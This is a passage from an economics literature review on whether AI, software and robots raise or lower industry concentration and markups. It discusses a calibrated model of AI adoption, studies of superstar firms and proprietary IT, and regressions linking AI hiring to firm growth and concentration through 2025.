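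The location of the peak therefore depends partly on which firms count as the top. Firooz and colleagues find the same rise and fall in the share of the top 1%, but if a falling fixed cost drives the change, that share should peak earlier. The top 10% could be losing share in a market while the share of the top 1% or the HHI moves differently.

### Why the average markup can keep rising

When AI gets cheaper, the sales-weighted average markup rises at every level of adoption, even after concentration has started to fall, because every user's marginal cost falls and each keeps part of the saving, as in the 5% example above. Sales also move towards smaller firms with lower markups, but this lowers the average by less than the retained savings raise it.

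When the fixed cost falls instead, the average markup rises and then falls. The first new adopters are large firms with high markups, and adopting lets them grow and raise their markups further. Later adopters are smaller. They also raise their markups, but they take sales from the largest firms, whose size and markups then shrink.

So if cheaper AI is the driver and adoption is past the point where concentration peaks, concentration falls while markups rise. An antitrust agency would conclude that competition was getting stronger if it looked only at the top firms' share, and weaker if it looked only at markups. Customers could still be better off, since firms pass on most of their savings.

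Firooz and colleagues think cheaper AI has been the main driver, because in their regressions markups rose with AI hiring throughout 2010–2025. They estimate that the relative price of graphics processors, which run most AI, fell about 43-fold over that period, with the last two years extrapolated from the earlier trend. But a firm that rents a finished tool by subscription may avoid much of the fixed cost of adoption. If this lower fixed cost is now the main change, the average markup should eventually fall too.

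All of this assumes that larger firms have higher markups. Mertens and Mottironi found the reverse in data that included product prices. If they are right, moving sales to smaller firms would raise the average markup instead of lowering it, and the difference between the two cases could disappear.

### When firms use their own data

In the main version of the model, a firm benefits from its own data only by selling it. Firooz and colleagues justify this by noting that many firms are still reluctant to feed private data into AI systems. In a second version, a firm's own data makes its AI work better. The top firms' share still rises and then falls, and the average markup behaves as before, even though this change should favour large firms and could in principle make concentration rise without limit.

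That is weaker evidence against the data feedback loop than it sounds, because the model's loop is weak. Data has an exponent of 0.3 inside the AI input, and AI has an exponent of 0.3 in its combination with skilled workers, so the overall exponent on data is 0.09. A firm with ten times as much data as a rival therefore gets only about 1.23 times as much (10^0.09) from the same AI and skilled staff. Firooz and colleagues chose the 0.3 exponent on data as an illustration and did not estimate it. A larger value might keep concentration rising for longer.

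### The subsidy

Firooz and colleagues also ask whether a government should tax or subsidise AI. They find that welfare is highest when the government pays firms that use AI a subsidy of about 3% of their revenue. The gain is equivalent to about 0.35% more consumption, or $210 a year for a household that spends $60,000. In the version of the model with firms' own data, the best subsidy is 4% and the gain is 0.4%.

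A subsidy helps because firms with market power sell too little. If one more unit costs $10 to make and a customer would pay $12 for it, society gains from making it, but the firm may refuse because selling it would mean lowering the price for everyone else. AI users in the model are large firms with high markups, so they underproduce the most, and a payment that grows with revenue encourages them to expand. Edmond and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a 2019 draft that does not include AI. They find that the ideal subsidy for each extra dollar of sales rises with firm size, and that taxes aimed at large firms reduce both markups and productivity.

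At 3%, the subsidy raises productivity and the average markup but lowers the top 10%'s share, because it also leads smaller firms to adopt AI. A tax on AI users lowers welfare, and a small one increases the top firms' share, so a tax meant to limit concentration could raise it.

The case for the subsidy is fragile for two reasons. First, much of the benefit comes from the firms' size rather than their use of AI, and Firooz and colleagues do not compare the AI subsidy with a subsidy to large firms in general. Second, they assume that the government can raise the money without distorting behaviour. AI users have about a third of employment in the model. If they also have about a third of sales, the subsidy costs about 1% of all sales. If raising each dollar of tax wastes 30 cents, the waste is about 0.3% of sales, which would cancel most of the gain.

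### How far to trust the forecast

Firooz and colleagues take most parameters from earlier research and choose the last five to match five facts.

| Fact | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| AI jobs as a share of all job adverts, 2025 | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| Growth in that share ÷ fall in the price of AI | 0.125 | 0.128 |
| Firms that use AI | 18% | 15.2% |
| Share of employment at those firms | 32% | 33.8% |
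| Pay of skilled workers relative to others | 1.65 | 1.61 |

None of the five facts concerns concentration, so the good match is little evidence for the forecast. The largest and most important miss is the share of firms using AI, which is 15.2% in the model and 18% in the real economy. At 15.2%, the calibrated economy is almost exactly at the peak, where a little more adoption hardly changes the top firms' share. At 18%, the real economy would be only slightly past it.

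The 18% and 32% figures come from a US Census Bureau survey, which Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analyse in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The Census rate had risen to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Other measures are much higher. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues found that 69% of firms in four countries were using AI.

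These numbers do not establish that the economy is well past the peak, because the 15% threshold comes from a model fitted to the 18% figure. A model fitted to 69% would have different parameters and possibly a different peak. If adoption has been far beyond the peak for some time, concentration should already be falling where AI spreads fastest, but in Firooz and colleagues' regressions, the link between AI hiring and concentration faded after 2018 without turning negative.

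The cutoff is a more serious problem. In the calibrated model, all of the top 10% of firms already use AI, so every new adopter is smaller and takes sales from them. But many large firms don't use AI yet. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts Census data showing that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50. When the remaining large firms adopt, they could raise concentration even though total adoption is above 15%.

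Existing users could also do much more with AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, such as sales or accounting. If large firms extend it to the rest of their work faster than small firms start using it, the usage margin would remain the stronger one for longer.

The model's firms are also too similar in size. Firooz and colleagues set the spread of productivity using an estimate of how much a firm's productivity fluctuates over time, which can be much smaller than the lasting differences between firms. Before AI, a firm at the 99th percentile produces only about three times as much as the median one, a much smaller gap than in real industries, which include both Walmart and corner shops. This similarity also lets the model match the employment figure. With realistic firm sizes and a strict cutoff, the largest 15% of firms would employ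 far more than a third of workers. If the largest firms were much larger, a few medium-sized adopters would take a smaller share of the market from them, and the peak in concentration could move.

Because the model is static, it compares one settled economy with another and does not show when changes happen. Firms often pay for retraining and reorganisation years before they benefit, and large firms can usually bear that wait more easily, so concentration could rise during the transition even if it ends up lower.

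The model's fixed set of goods producers is a bigger limitation for studying competition. When Firooz and colleagues write that "entry" reduces concentration, they mean that existing firms start using AI. Only AI suppliers can enter in the model, so it leaves out the effects on start-ups in other industries, which drive the results of De Ridder and Konishi. AI that helped new firms enter would reduce concentration sooner than the model predicts, and AI that deterred them would have the opposite effect.

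Firooz and colleagues mark the August 2026 version as an incomplete draft, and some details are unresolved. For example, the fixed cost of AI rises with productivity when a firm decides whether to adopt, but not in the equation for the economy's total spending. Correcting this would probably change the results little, since adopters are only modestly more productive than other firms. The 15% and 3% figures could still change in a later version.

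## Industry records of computers, software and robots

Firms used computers, software and robots for decades before generative AI, and US industries became more concentrated over much of that time. Economists have tried to find out whether the technology was responsible. This is difficult because large and growing firms also buy more technology, so a correlation between technology use and concentration could reflect causation in either direction.

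### Superstar firms

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used the US Economic Census, which covers both private and listed firms, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. They followed 676 industries in six sectors that account for about 80% of employment and output. The data run from 1982 to 2012, but start in 1992 for finance and for utilities and transport. In every sector, the top firms' share of industry sales rose on average.

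| Sector | Average share of top four firms | Change every five years, top four | Change every five years, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 22.1% | +2.3 points | +2.7 points |
| Finance | 28.2% | +1.8 | +3.3 |
| Utilities and transport | 32.7% | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Manufacturing | 43.0% | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Wholesale | 24.6% | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| Services | 13.6% | +0.8 | +1.0 |

Over 30 years, this adds up to about 14 percentage points for the top four firms in an average retail industry and 6 in an average manufacturing industry. The top firms' share of employment rose by less.

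Autor and colleagues attribute the trend to superstar firms. In their model, if customers can compare prices more easily, for example online, they move to the most efficient firms, and the least efficient ones close. Concentration rises because competition has become tougher. Technology that suits large firms better would also shift sales to them, and Autor and colleagues treat it as one of several possible causes.

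They test the idea with the labour share, the part of a firm's value added that it pays to workers. Superstar firms have lower labour shares than other firms, so the overall share should fall as these firms grow, even if no firm's own share changes. In manufacturing, the payroll share fell by 16.1 percentage points between 1982 and 2012. About 13.2 points came from business moving between surviving firms, and only 2.9 from changes at the average surviving firm. If competition had weakened everywhere, most firms should have raised their markups and seen their labour shares fall. Other ways of splitting the change attribute more of it to falls within firms, though mainly the largest ones.

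The model also predicts that concentration should rise most in innovative industries, and it did, but the relationship is weak. In manufacturing, the correlation between growth in the top four firms' share and growth in value added per worker was 0.13, so one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. For patents per worker, the correlation was 0.09. None of these tests measures how much technology each firm used, so they support the superstar account but don't identify what caused concentration to rise.

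Turnover among the largest US firms has also fallen, which is a less favourable sign for competition. Of the 500 largest listed US firms in 2000, 66% had been in that group five years earlier. By 2015 the figure was 82%. This might mean that the leaders kept improving, or that challengers found it harder to displace them.

### A much longer trend

Concentration was rising long before firms had computers. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised US tax statistics that go back to 1918. The largest 1% of corporations held 70% of corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. Their share of sales rose from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018. The timing differed between sectors:

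| Share of assets held by the top 1% | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 54% | 86% |

Nearly two-thirds of the increase in manufacturing concentration came by the 1970s, before most factories had computers or robots. In services and trade, most of the increase came later, as computers spread. Digital technology alone therefore leaves much of the increase unexplained.

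The top 1% of US corporations grew from about 4,600 firms in 1930 to 58,000 in 2010, as the total number of corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. Kwon and colleagues find similar trends when they use a fixed number of firms, such as the top 5,000, or measure the top 1% as a share of the top 10%. A more important limitation for studying competition is that they assign all of a company's business to its main industry. A company that expands into new towns or products gets larger in these data even if it makes those markets more competitive.

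Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power, and their profit data give little sign that it grew along with concentration. Profits as a share of sales have no long-run trend, and the gap in profitability between the top 1% of corporations and the rest has not changed noticeably.

In an earlier version of their paper, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2021) found that concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and at the times one would expect. This fits the idea that large fixed costs favour large firms, with software as a recent example. But it is a correlation, and firms that already dominate an industry may have more money to invest.

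### Software and computers

Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, studied proprietary IT, the systems that firms develop for their own use. Firms invest about $250 billion a year in proprietary software. Bessen estimates that proprietary IT accounts for most of the growth in US industry concentration and that the top four firms in each industry benefit disproportionately. Industries that use more proprietary IT also have higher operating margins, and their top four firms have relatively larger establishments and higher output per worker. The higher margins could reflect market power, but they could also cover the cost of the software.

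To separate cause from correlation, Bessen uses an instrumental variable, which affects how much technology an industry uses and affects concentration only through that use. Suppose that industries with a lot of desk work adopted software early because it suited their jobs. Comparing them with other industries would show the effect of software, as long as desk work doesn't affect concentration in some other way. Bessen's estimates are causal if the instrument meets this condition, but the data can't fully confirm that it does.

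Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, use US census records on about 5,000 individual firms. Their model emphasises a firm's ability to copy its best methods from one site to another. Suppose a chain has three branches with costs of $8, $10 and $12 per item. If software lets the weaker branches close half the gap with the best one, their costs fall to $9 and $10, and the chain's average falls from $10 to $9. A shop with one branch has no other branch to copy from. Their main example is Walmart, which expanded quickly with the help of supply-chain software and whose market share rose from 9% in 1987 to about 30% around 2000.

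In the data, a 1% increase in IT intensity raises a firm's sales by more than $1 million, with larger effects for larger firms. The effect on employment is smaller, and it disappears when Brynjolfsson and colleagues use an instrumental variable. They call this "scale without mass", because firms can serve many more customers without hiring in proportion. They also compare changes within firms over several years (long differences), which removes permanent differences between firms, such as a long-standing culture of good management. They conclude that the link is probably causal. But long differences can't rule out the possibility that a new growth plan leads a firm both to buy software and to open branches, so the causal claim depends mainly on the instrument.

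The effect on whole industries looks small. A 1% increase in IT intensity goes with a 0.01% increase in the top four firms' share of sales. Doubling IT intensity would therefore raise a 40% share to only 40.3%, and a tenfold increase would raise it to 40.9%. Even if the 0.01 is in percentage points, a tenfold increase would add only 2.3 points. The two studies measure IT differently, but this estimate is hard to reconcile with Bessen's finding that software explains most of the rise in concentration. The studies agree on the direction of the effect, but its size remains uncertain.

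The link between IT and firm size has changed direction over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues review older studies, including one covering 1976 to 1989 in which firms got smaller after investing in IT. Hitt's 1999 study of 549 large public firms found that those using more IT did less of their production in-house. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this pattern to early IT mainly making it cheaper to deal with outside suppliers. Later systems kept a company's accounts, stock and staff records in one place, which made it cheaper to run a large firm.

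Large firms may also gain more when IT gets cheaper because they use more of it relative to their size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024), who studied French firms' spending on software and hardware and found that larger firms use IT more intensively. Suppose a small firm spends 1% of its costs on IT and a large one spends 3%. If the price of IT halves and neither firm buys more, the small firm saves 0.5% of its costs and the large one saves 1.5%. The spending pattern alone doesn't show that IT made the large firms large, since growth may also create a need for more IT.

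Studies of other countries find a similar link between technology and concentration, which makes a purely American cause less likely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a cross-country paper by Bajgar, Criscuolo and Timmis (2021), which considers intangible capital more broadly. But industries with a few growing leaders may invest more in intangibles everywhere, so this comparison also leaves the direction of causation unclear.

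### Robots

Robots are a useful comparison because they replace workers more directly than most software does. *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, by Firooz, Liu and Wang, compares the number of robots per thousand workers with the share of sales that went to the top 1% of listed firms in 12 US manufacturing industries from 2007 to 2018. Once fixed differences between industries and trends common to all of them are removed, a doubling of robot density is associated with an increase of about 1.5 percentage points in the top firms' share of sales and almost no change in their share of employment.

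Their explanation is that the fixed cost of using robots leads large firms to adopt them first and gain sales. Employment concentrates less because the growing firms need fewer workers per unit of sales. Suppose large firms have 40% of both sales and workers, and robots help them raise their share of sales to 50%. If they still needed as many workers per unit of sales as other firms, their share of employment would also rise to 50%. It would rise to only 44% if robots cut that number by a fifth, and would stay at 40% if robots cut it by a third.

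Industries may have bought robots because their leading firms were already growing. Firooz, Liu and Wang therefore instrument for US robot density with the previous year's density in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. Those countries adopted robots before the United States, partly because their populations were ageing faster. With this method, a doubling of robot density goes with a rise of about 2.6 points in the top firms' share of sales.

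Firooz, Liu and Wang (2023) described this result as causal, but in the later version they warn against reading it as direct evidence of a causal effect. A global change in an industry could affect both robot use in Europe and concentration in the United States. Robot use in Europe could also drive weak European firms out of business, which would help large American firms sell more abroad. The instrument is also weak because it predicts American robot use poorly, although the sales result passes a test designed for weak instruments.

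The sample has only 12 industries and leaves out car making, a heavy user of robots, because too few car makers are listed. The instrumental-variable estimates for sales and employment also do not differ statistically from each other. The claim that robots concentrate sales more than employment therefore rests largely on the model and on the broader trend, in which the gap between sales concentration and employment concentration widened.

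In the calibrated model, a 40% fall in the price of robots, about as large as the actual fall over two decades, explains about 49% of the rise in sales concentration in US manufacturing and about a quarter of the gap that opened between sales and employment concentration. These figures assume the model's mechanism is right, so they estimate how large the effect could be but don't test whether it exists.

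Like Firooz, Leduc and Liu's model of AI, the model has a turning point beyond which cheaper robots lower concentration. The United States seems to have been well short of that point. In a survey covering 2016 to 2018 that Firooz, Liu and Wang use, 8.7% of manufacturers had robots, and those firms employed 45.1% of manufacturing workers.

### Other explanations for rising concentration

One rival explanation is that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms to the rest. Using data from 24 countries, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal found that the productivity gap between the world's leading firms and others widened between 2001 and 2013. Autor and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how soon later patents cite new ones. In industries where the share of a patent's citations that came in its first five years was 10 points lower, concentration rose 3.3 points more. This is a correlation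 too, but it supports the explanation.

However, slower diffusion and technology overlap as explanations. Bessen (2018) argues that leading firms' proprietary IT is a sign that technical knowledge is spreading more slowly. Rivals can't copy a system they can't see or buy, so the leader's advantage lasts. A patent citation test can't distinguish an industry where software is hard to copy from one where knowledge spreads slowly for another reason, such as aggressive use of patents.

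Weaker antitrust enforcement in the United States is another possible cause of rising concentration. Autor and colleagues doubt that it is the main one because concentration also rose in Europe, where enforcement has if anything become stricter. They cite Bajgar and colleagues, who found that the top tenth of European firms increased their share of sales between 2001 and 2012 by about 2 percentage points in manufacturing and 3 in services. Döttling, Gutiérrez and Philippon had reported falling concentration in Europe, but Bajgar and colleagues attribute the difference to a company database with incomplete coverage. Bajgar and colleagues' result is more convincing because they used official records that cover nearly all firms.

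The European evidence counts against weak American enforcement as the main explanation but does not rule out that it contributed. Autor and colleagues accept that weak enforcement may matter in some industries, such as healthcare. In the long-run data, lax enforcement since the 1980s can't explain the earlier rise in manufacturing concentration, but retail and services became much more concentrated in the same decades that enforcement weakened. Neither study compares otherwise similar industries under strict and lax enforcement, which would be a more direct test.

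Globalisation can also increase concentration, by letting efficient firms sell to a larger market and exposing weak ones to imports. Autor and colleagues found that US manufacturing industries with faster growth in Chinese imports tended to become more concentrated, but the relationship was imprecise and statistically significant only up to 2007. Concentration also rose in retail and other sectors that face little foreign competition. Kwon and colleagues found that most of the rise in manufacturing concentration came before trade expanded in the 1970s. Trade is therefore unlikely to explain the overall trend, though it may explain part of it in particular industries.

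A census of American production leaves out imports, so it can overstate how concentrated a market is. If three firms make all the bicycles produced in the United States but half of the bicycles sold there are imported, the three firms have 100% of domestic production but only 50% of the market. The problem is smaller in retail and services, where imports are rare.

### Rented tools

Bessen's estimate doesn't apply directly to rented software, because a firm's competitors can rent it too. If lack of access was the main obstacle for small firms, renting should weaken the link between IT and concentration.

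But small firms may not use a technology even when anyone can buy it. Robot makers sell to any manufacturer, yet only about one in eleven US manufacturers used robots in 2016–18. As with subscriptions, paying the price is only part of what it takes to use them. Software suppliers likewise sell systems that keep a company's records in one place, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these systems, together with cloud computing, helped large firms grow.

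A large firm could keep some of its advantage even if all firms rented the same tool at the same price. A chain with 1,000 branches could use rented software to spread its best branch's methods to the other 999. A firm that uses IT more intensively would also save more if subscription prices fell, as in the example based on the French research.

Firooz, Liu and Wang conjecture that cheaper ordinary capital equipment could instead reduce concentration, because far more firms use it than use robots. Rented AI could resemble either. A chatbot that can draft letters on the first day is closer to ordinary equipment, while an AI system that a firm must connect to its stock records and build its warehouse routines around is closer to a robot.

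## AI hiring records, firm growth and concentration from 2010 to 2025

Company accounts don't list AI spending separately, so researchers have had to measure it indirectly. Building non-generative AI usually required specialists, so job postings and resumes can indicate which firms were investing in AI.

### Counting AI workers

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, identified AI jobs using 180 million US job adverts that a data company had tagged with the skills required. They scored each skill by the share of adverts asking for it that also mentioned AI or one of its main branches, such as machine learning. This score is 0.9 for TensorFlow, a tool for building machine-learning systems, and 0.003 for Microsoft Office. An advert counts as an AI job if the average score of its skills is above 0.1. For example, an advert asking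 for TensorFlow, Microsoft Office and two skills unrelated to AI would score about 0.23 and count.

They then searched for the 67 terms most closely tied to AI in resumes covering about 64% of the US workforce. They counted a person as an AI worker in a given year if one of these terms appeared in their job title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from about that time. They measured a firm's AI investment as the rise in the percentage of its US staff who were AI workers. Resumes leave out jobs that a firm advertised but never filled, and they include staff who joined when the firm bought another company. Job adverts include the unfilled jobs and leave out the acquired staff, but they gave similar results.

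AI workers' share of staff at listed US firms rose from 0.04% in 2007 to 0.29% in 2018. Between 2010 and 2018, the share did not rise at the median firm, but it rose by 0.35 percentage points at the 90th percentile and by 2.22 points at the 99th.

Firooz and colleagues use a simpler method on adverts that run to 2025. They count an advert as an AI job if it contains a term from a fixed list, part of which they asked ChatGPT to write to cover generative AI. Some terms have other meanings. "PPO" is a way of training language models but also a common type of American health plan, and "transformers" are also electrical equipment. Only about 0.5% of adverts counted as AI jobs in 2010, which suggests false matches were uncommon. By 2025 the share was above 2.5%.

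### What hiring records leave out

Babina's 2026 review of AI data also separates measures of what firms do from measures of what investors believe they do. A jump in a firm's share price after it announces an AI project, for example, would measure investors' beliefs. Hiring records measure what firms do, but mostly the building of AI in-house.

*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) gives an example of AI use that hiring records can miss. In 2025 the consulting firm KPMG applied an AI assistant sold by the software company SAP to 200,000 pages of its own records on past software projects. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG did not train a model, and its competitors can buy the same assistant but not KPMG's records. A firm that did the same without hiring any AI specialists would have no AI investment in the hiring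 data.

Castellacci reviewed 44 firm-level studies of AI and found only six that compare building AI with buying it. Few researchers have data on both, since patents identify only firms that build AI and a supplier's customer records identify only firms that buy it. In one of the six, Calvino and Fontanelli found that firms that developed their own AI still had higher productivity after controlling for which kinds of firms adopt AI, whereas firms that bought it did not. If this holds generally, hiring records capture the kind of AI that contributed most to firms' growth before generative AI. Hoffreumon and colleagues found that firms that buy AI also tend to build it, so hiring may be a fair guide to a firm's total use.

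Babina and colleagues looked for AI that firms had bought by searching the resumes for about a hundred commercial products, including IBM Watson and Salesforce Einstein. Adding these products to their measure hardly changed the results. But the search misses products that staff didn't mention on their resumes, and it stops in 2018, before firms could subscribe to a chatbot.

The lack of small firms is a bigger gap in the data. The main sample has 1,052 firms, all publicly listed and with at least 20 US jobs in the resume data. Even if smaller firms were included, the measure would be unreliable for them. If a firm with 30 employees hires one AI specialist, its share of AI workers rises by about 3.3 percentage points, a larger increase than at 99% of the listed firms.

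### Growth at firms that hired AI workers

Babina and colleagues used long differences, comparing changes in each firm's size from 2010 to 2018 with changes in its share of AI workers over the same period. They excluded technology companies to study the use of AI rather than its invention, and they controlled for each firm's industry, initial size, cash, age and location.

Firms whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than others' had an extra 19.5% growth in sales, or about 2% a year, as well as an extra 18.1% in employment and 22.3% in market value. The top tenth of firms by AI investment increased their sales by 54% more than the rest. Babina and colleagues caution that a firm could not get this growth by hiring AI staff alone, since it would also have to spend money on developing and selling new products.

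The gains differ by the size of the firm in 2010:

| Extra growth per standard deviation of AI investment | Sales | Employment | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third of firms | −0.1% | −2.1% | 0.8% |
| Middle third | 18.3% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Largest third | 20.4% | 18.2% | 24.2% |

The figures for the smallest third of firms are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Babina and colleagues emphasise that the gain increases with firm size, but the middle third did nearly as well as the largest in sales and employment. The results barely change when the top 5% of firms are excluded, so the gains extended well beyond a few superstar firms.

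Large firms and firms with more cash also invested more in AI. Babina and colleagues attribute the larger gains at large firms to their stocks of data, which fits the data feedback loop. Cash could also be part of the explanation, because AI projects take years to pay off and firms with cash can wait.

Firms with high markups in 2010 did not invest significantly more in AI than other firms, so there is little evidence here that AI raised the average markup by shifting sales to high-markup firms.

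Firms that invested more in AI in a given year had grown no faster than other firms in the two years before, and their extra sales growth appeared only two to three years afterwards. This timing counts against the explanation that fast-growing firms hired more AI staff because they could afford to. The estimates also stay about the same after controlling for investment in other information technology, robots and data analysis. A new strategy could still have led a firm both to hire AI workers and to expand.

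### The university instrument

To deal with this, Babina and colleagues looked for something that made AI hiring easier for some firms than for others, regardless of their plans. AI graduates were scarce in the 2010s, and firms tend to keep recruiting from the same few universities. A manufacturer that had always hired engineers from a university with many AI researchers could find AI graduates more easily than one that recruited elsewhere. Their instrument for AI hiring is the share of a firm's science and engineering staff in 2010 who came from universities in the top 5% by number of AI researchers in 2005–2009.

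With this method and a full set of controls, one standard deviation more AI investment raises sales by 32%, employment by 33% and market value by 36%. These are larger than the plain long-difference estimates, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Universities with strong AI departments are often famous and good at computer science generally, so links to them could help firms grow in other ways. Babina and colleagues therefore control for a firm's links to the top ten universities and to those strong in computer science. They also find that firms with links to AI-strong universities were not growing faster before 2010 and had not been hiring more of their graduates. These graduates may still have brought other skills that became valuable in the 2010s. The instrument also predicts AI hiring only moderately well, with an F-statistic of 13 to 19 for the sales estimates, compared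 with a common minimum of 10.

The evidence that AI investment caused firms to grow is fairly strong, at least for listed firms whose AI hiring depended on the supply of graduates. It is less informative about firms that rent AI.

### New products and productivity

The growth came with new products. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with about 13% more trademarks, which firms register when they launch a product, and about 23% more product patents. The machinery maker Caterpillar, for example, used AI to make its machines safer and more flexible. Patents on production processes did not increase.

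AI did not make firms measurably more efficient in this period. Their operating expenses rose by 19.1%, almost as much as their sales, and sales per worker did not change significantly. This fits poorly with models in which software helps large firms by lowering their unit costs. AI seems to have helped firms in the 2010s sell more products rather than make the same products more cheaply.

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found that AI investment went with faster productivity growth in recent years but not in the previous decade. According to Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, one standard deviation more AI investment went with 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker between 2018 and 2024, and 7.5 points more in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together. Babina, He and Jiang attribute the gains to AI staff who build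 lasting knowledge into a firm's systems and routines. Babina adds that the gains take several years to build up and are especially strong at firms that started with less of this knowledge, which could help some laggards catch up.

Sales per worker also rises when a firm charges more for the same work, so part of the recent gain could reflect higher prices. Separating higher prices from higher output per worker would require data on each firm's prices.

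### Concentration up to 2018

Growth at firms that invest in AI doesn't necessarily make an industry more concentrated. If every firm grew by 20%, their market shares would stay the same. Babina and colleagues therefore also compared 275 industries, again leaving out technology.

In industries where the share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more, the HHI rose by 180 points more on the 10,000-point scale, or by 120 points after controlling for the industry's size and wages in 2010. The largest firm's share of sales rose by 2.2 percentage points more, or 1.4 with controls. With controls, both results are significant only at the 10% level. Total sales and employment also grew faster in these industries, so the firms investing in AI were not just taking business from other listed firms.

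The university instrument shows that AI investment made individual firms grow, but neither the industry comparison nor the comparison of small and large firms uses it. Something else could have caused an industry both to hire AI workers and to become more concentrated. When shopping moves online, for example, retailers need software to recommend products, and the biggest websites take customers from smaller shops. Babina and colleagues acknowledge that their industry estimates may not be causal.

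Listed firms are only part of each industry, so Babina and colleagues also used the Economic Census. They found a larger rise in the HHI between 2012 and 2017 and a significant rise in the top four firms' share. They advise caution because their AI measure still covers only listed firms, but the concentration result does not seem to come just from leaving out private firms.

### Concentration and markups after 2018

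Firooz and colleagues ran similar regressions with job adverts and extended them to 2025. Their main sample includes only industries with at least five listed firms, which leaves 88 industries in the first period and 86 in the second. An appendix uses all industries, 170 in the first period and about 160 in the second. The table shows the change associated with one standard deviation more growth in an industry's share of AI jobs.

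| | 2010–2018, main sample | 2019–2025, main sample | 2010–2018, all industries | 2019–2025, all industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.056 | −0.018 |
| HHI (logarithm) | 0.262 | 0.006 | 0.204 | −0.025 |
| Markup (logarithm) | 0.052 | 0.042 | −0.002 | 0.035 |

From 2010 to 2018, the largest firm's share rose by 8.1 points more in the main sample, and the HHI by about 30% more. The 8.1-point figure is about four to six times what Babina and colleagues found, though the two teams measured AI differently and used different sets of industries. After 2018, the link between AI hiring and concentration is close to zero in the main sample. Across all industries, it is slightly negative but not statistically significant.

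The later estimate for the largest firm's share has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −2.5 to +2.7 points. That range excludes the 8.1 points estimated for the earlier period but includes the 1.4 to 2.2 points that Babina and colleagues found. The link clearly weakened in Firooz and colleagues' data, but a modest one may remain.

### Why the link with concentration may have faded

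Firooz and colleagues suggest that AI has spread to smaller firms, which are winning back sales, as in their model. The timing is a problem for this explanation. In the model, concentration rises with AI adoption until adoption reaches 15%, although more slowly near that level. The Census survey they rely on put adoption at about 18% only around the end of 2025, after several years of rapid growth, so adoption was probably below 15% for most of 2019–2025.

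Hiring has also probably become a worse measure of AI use since late 2022, because firms can subscribe to generative AI without hiring AI specialists. Random measurement error pulls estimated effects towards zero. If half of the variation in AI hiring were noise, a true effect of 8 points would appear as 4. Poor measurement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because nearly all of the variation would have to be noise to turn 8.1 points into 0.1, and the same hiring data still predict markups.

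It may also be too early to see the effects of generative AI. Growth in AI job adverts sped up from 2023, and Babina and colleagues found that sales responded after two to three years. With that lag, much of the hiring in the later period would have had little time to affect market shares by 2025.

The pandemic also disrupted sales in ways unrelated to AI. The regressions compare industries within the same broad sector, which removes shocks common to all of retail, for example, but not those that hit clothes shops harder than grocers. Random shocks of this kind would make the later estimates less precise, but those are about as precise as the earlier ones. The pandemic could have hidden a continuing effect of AI only if it increased concentration most in industries that hired few AI workers. This could have happened if, say, it closed many small firms in those industries, but the regressions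 don't test for it.

The sample is also small. The 86 industries belong to only 13 broad sectors, and industries with more job adverts get more weight, so a few large ones could drive the result.

Using only listed firms adds another source of error. Suppose an industry has five listed firms with sales of $40 million, $20 million, $20 million, $10 million and $10 million. If investors take one of the $20 million firms private, the largest firm's measured share rises from 40% to 50%, although no customer has switched. A private start-up could also take a large part of the market without appearing in the data. The Economic Census includes private firms, so its 2017 and 2022 editions could provide a better test of most of the later period.

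### Whether markups rose with AI

The link between AI hiring and markups is less consistent than it looks in the main sample. Across all industries there was no link in 2010–2018, and even in the main sample it was significant only at the 10% level. The evidence that markups rose with AI hiring comes mostly from after 2018. This weakens Firooz and colleagues' argument that cheaper AI drove adoption throughout the period, which relies on a positive link in both halves.

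Babina and colleagues report no change in markups at firms that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with 19.5% more sales and 17.7% higher cost of goods sold, so the ratio of sales to cost of goods sold rose by only about 2%. The ratio hardly changed when overhead was included in costs.

Firooz and colleagues' measure excludes overhead, so part of the rise they find could come from AI spending that firms record as overhead. New products could also raise the measure. If a machinery maker starts selling monitoring software, which costs little to supply to each extra customer, its average markup rises even if its machine prices stay the same.

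The regressions also leave out the effect of sales moving between firms, because Firooz and colleagues average the changes in each firm's own markup using weights from the start of the period. Such shifts accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in the average markup that De Loecker and colleagues measured. The model's prediction for the average markup includes these shifts, so the regressions test only part of that prediction.

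## Sudden changes in access to cloud computing and language models

Firms choose how many AI workers to hire, so whatever led them to hire could also explain a link between hiring and concentration. A natural experiment reduces this problem. It is an event outside firms' control, such as a new law or a sudden fall in price, that changes access to a technology for some firms more than others.

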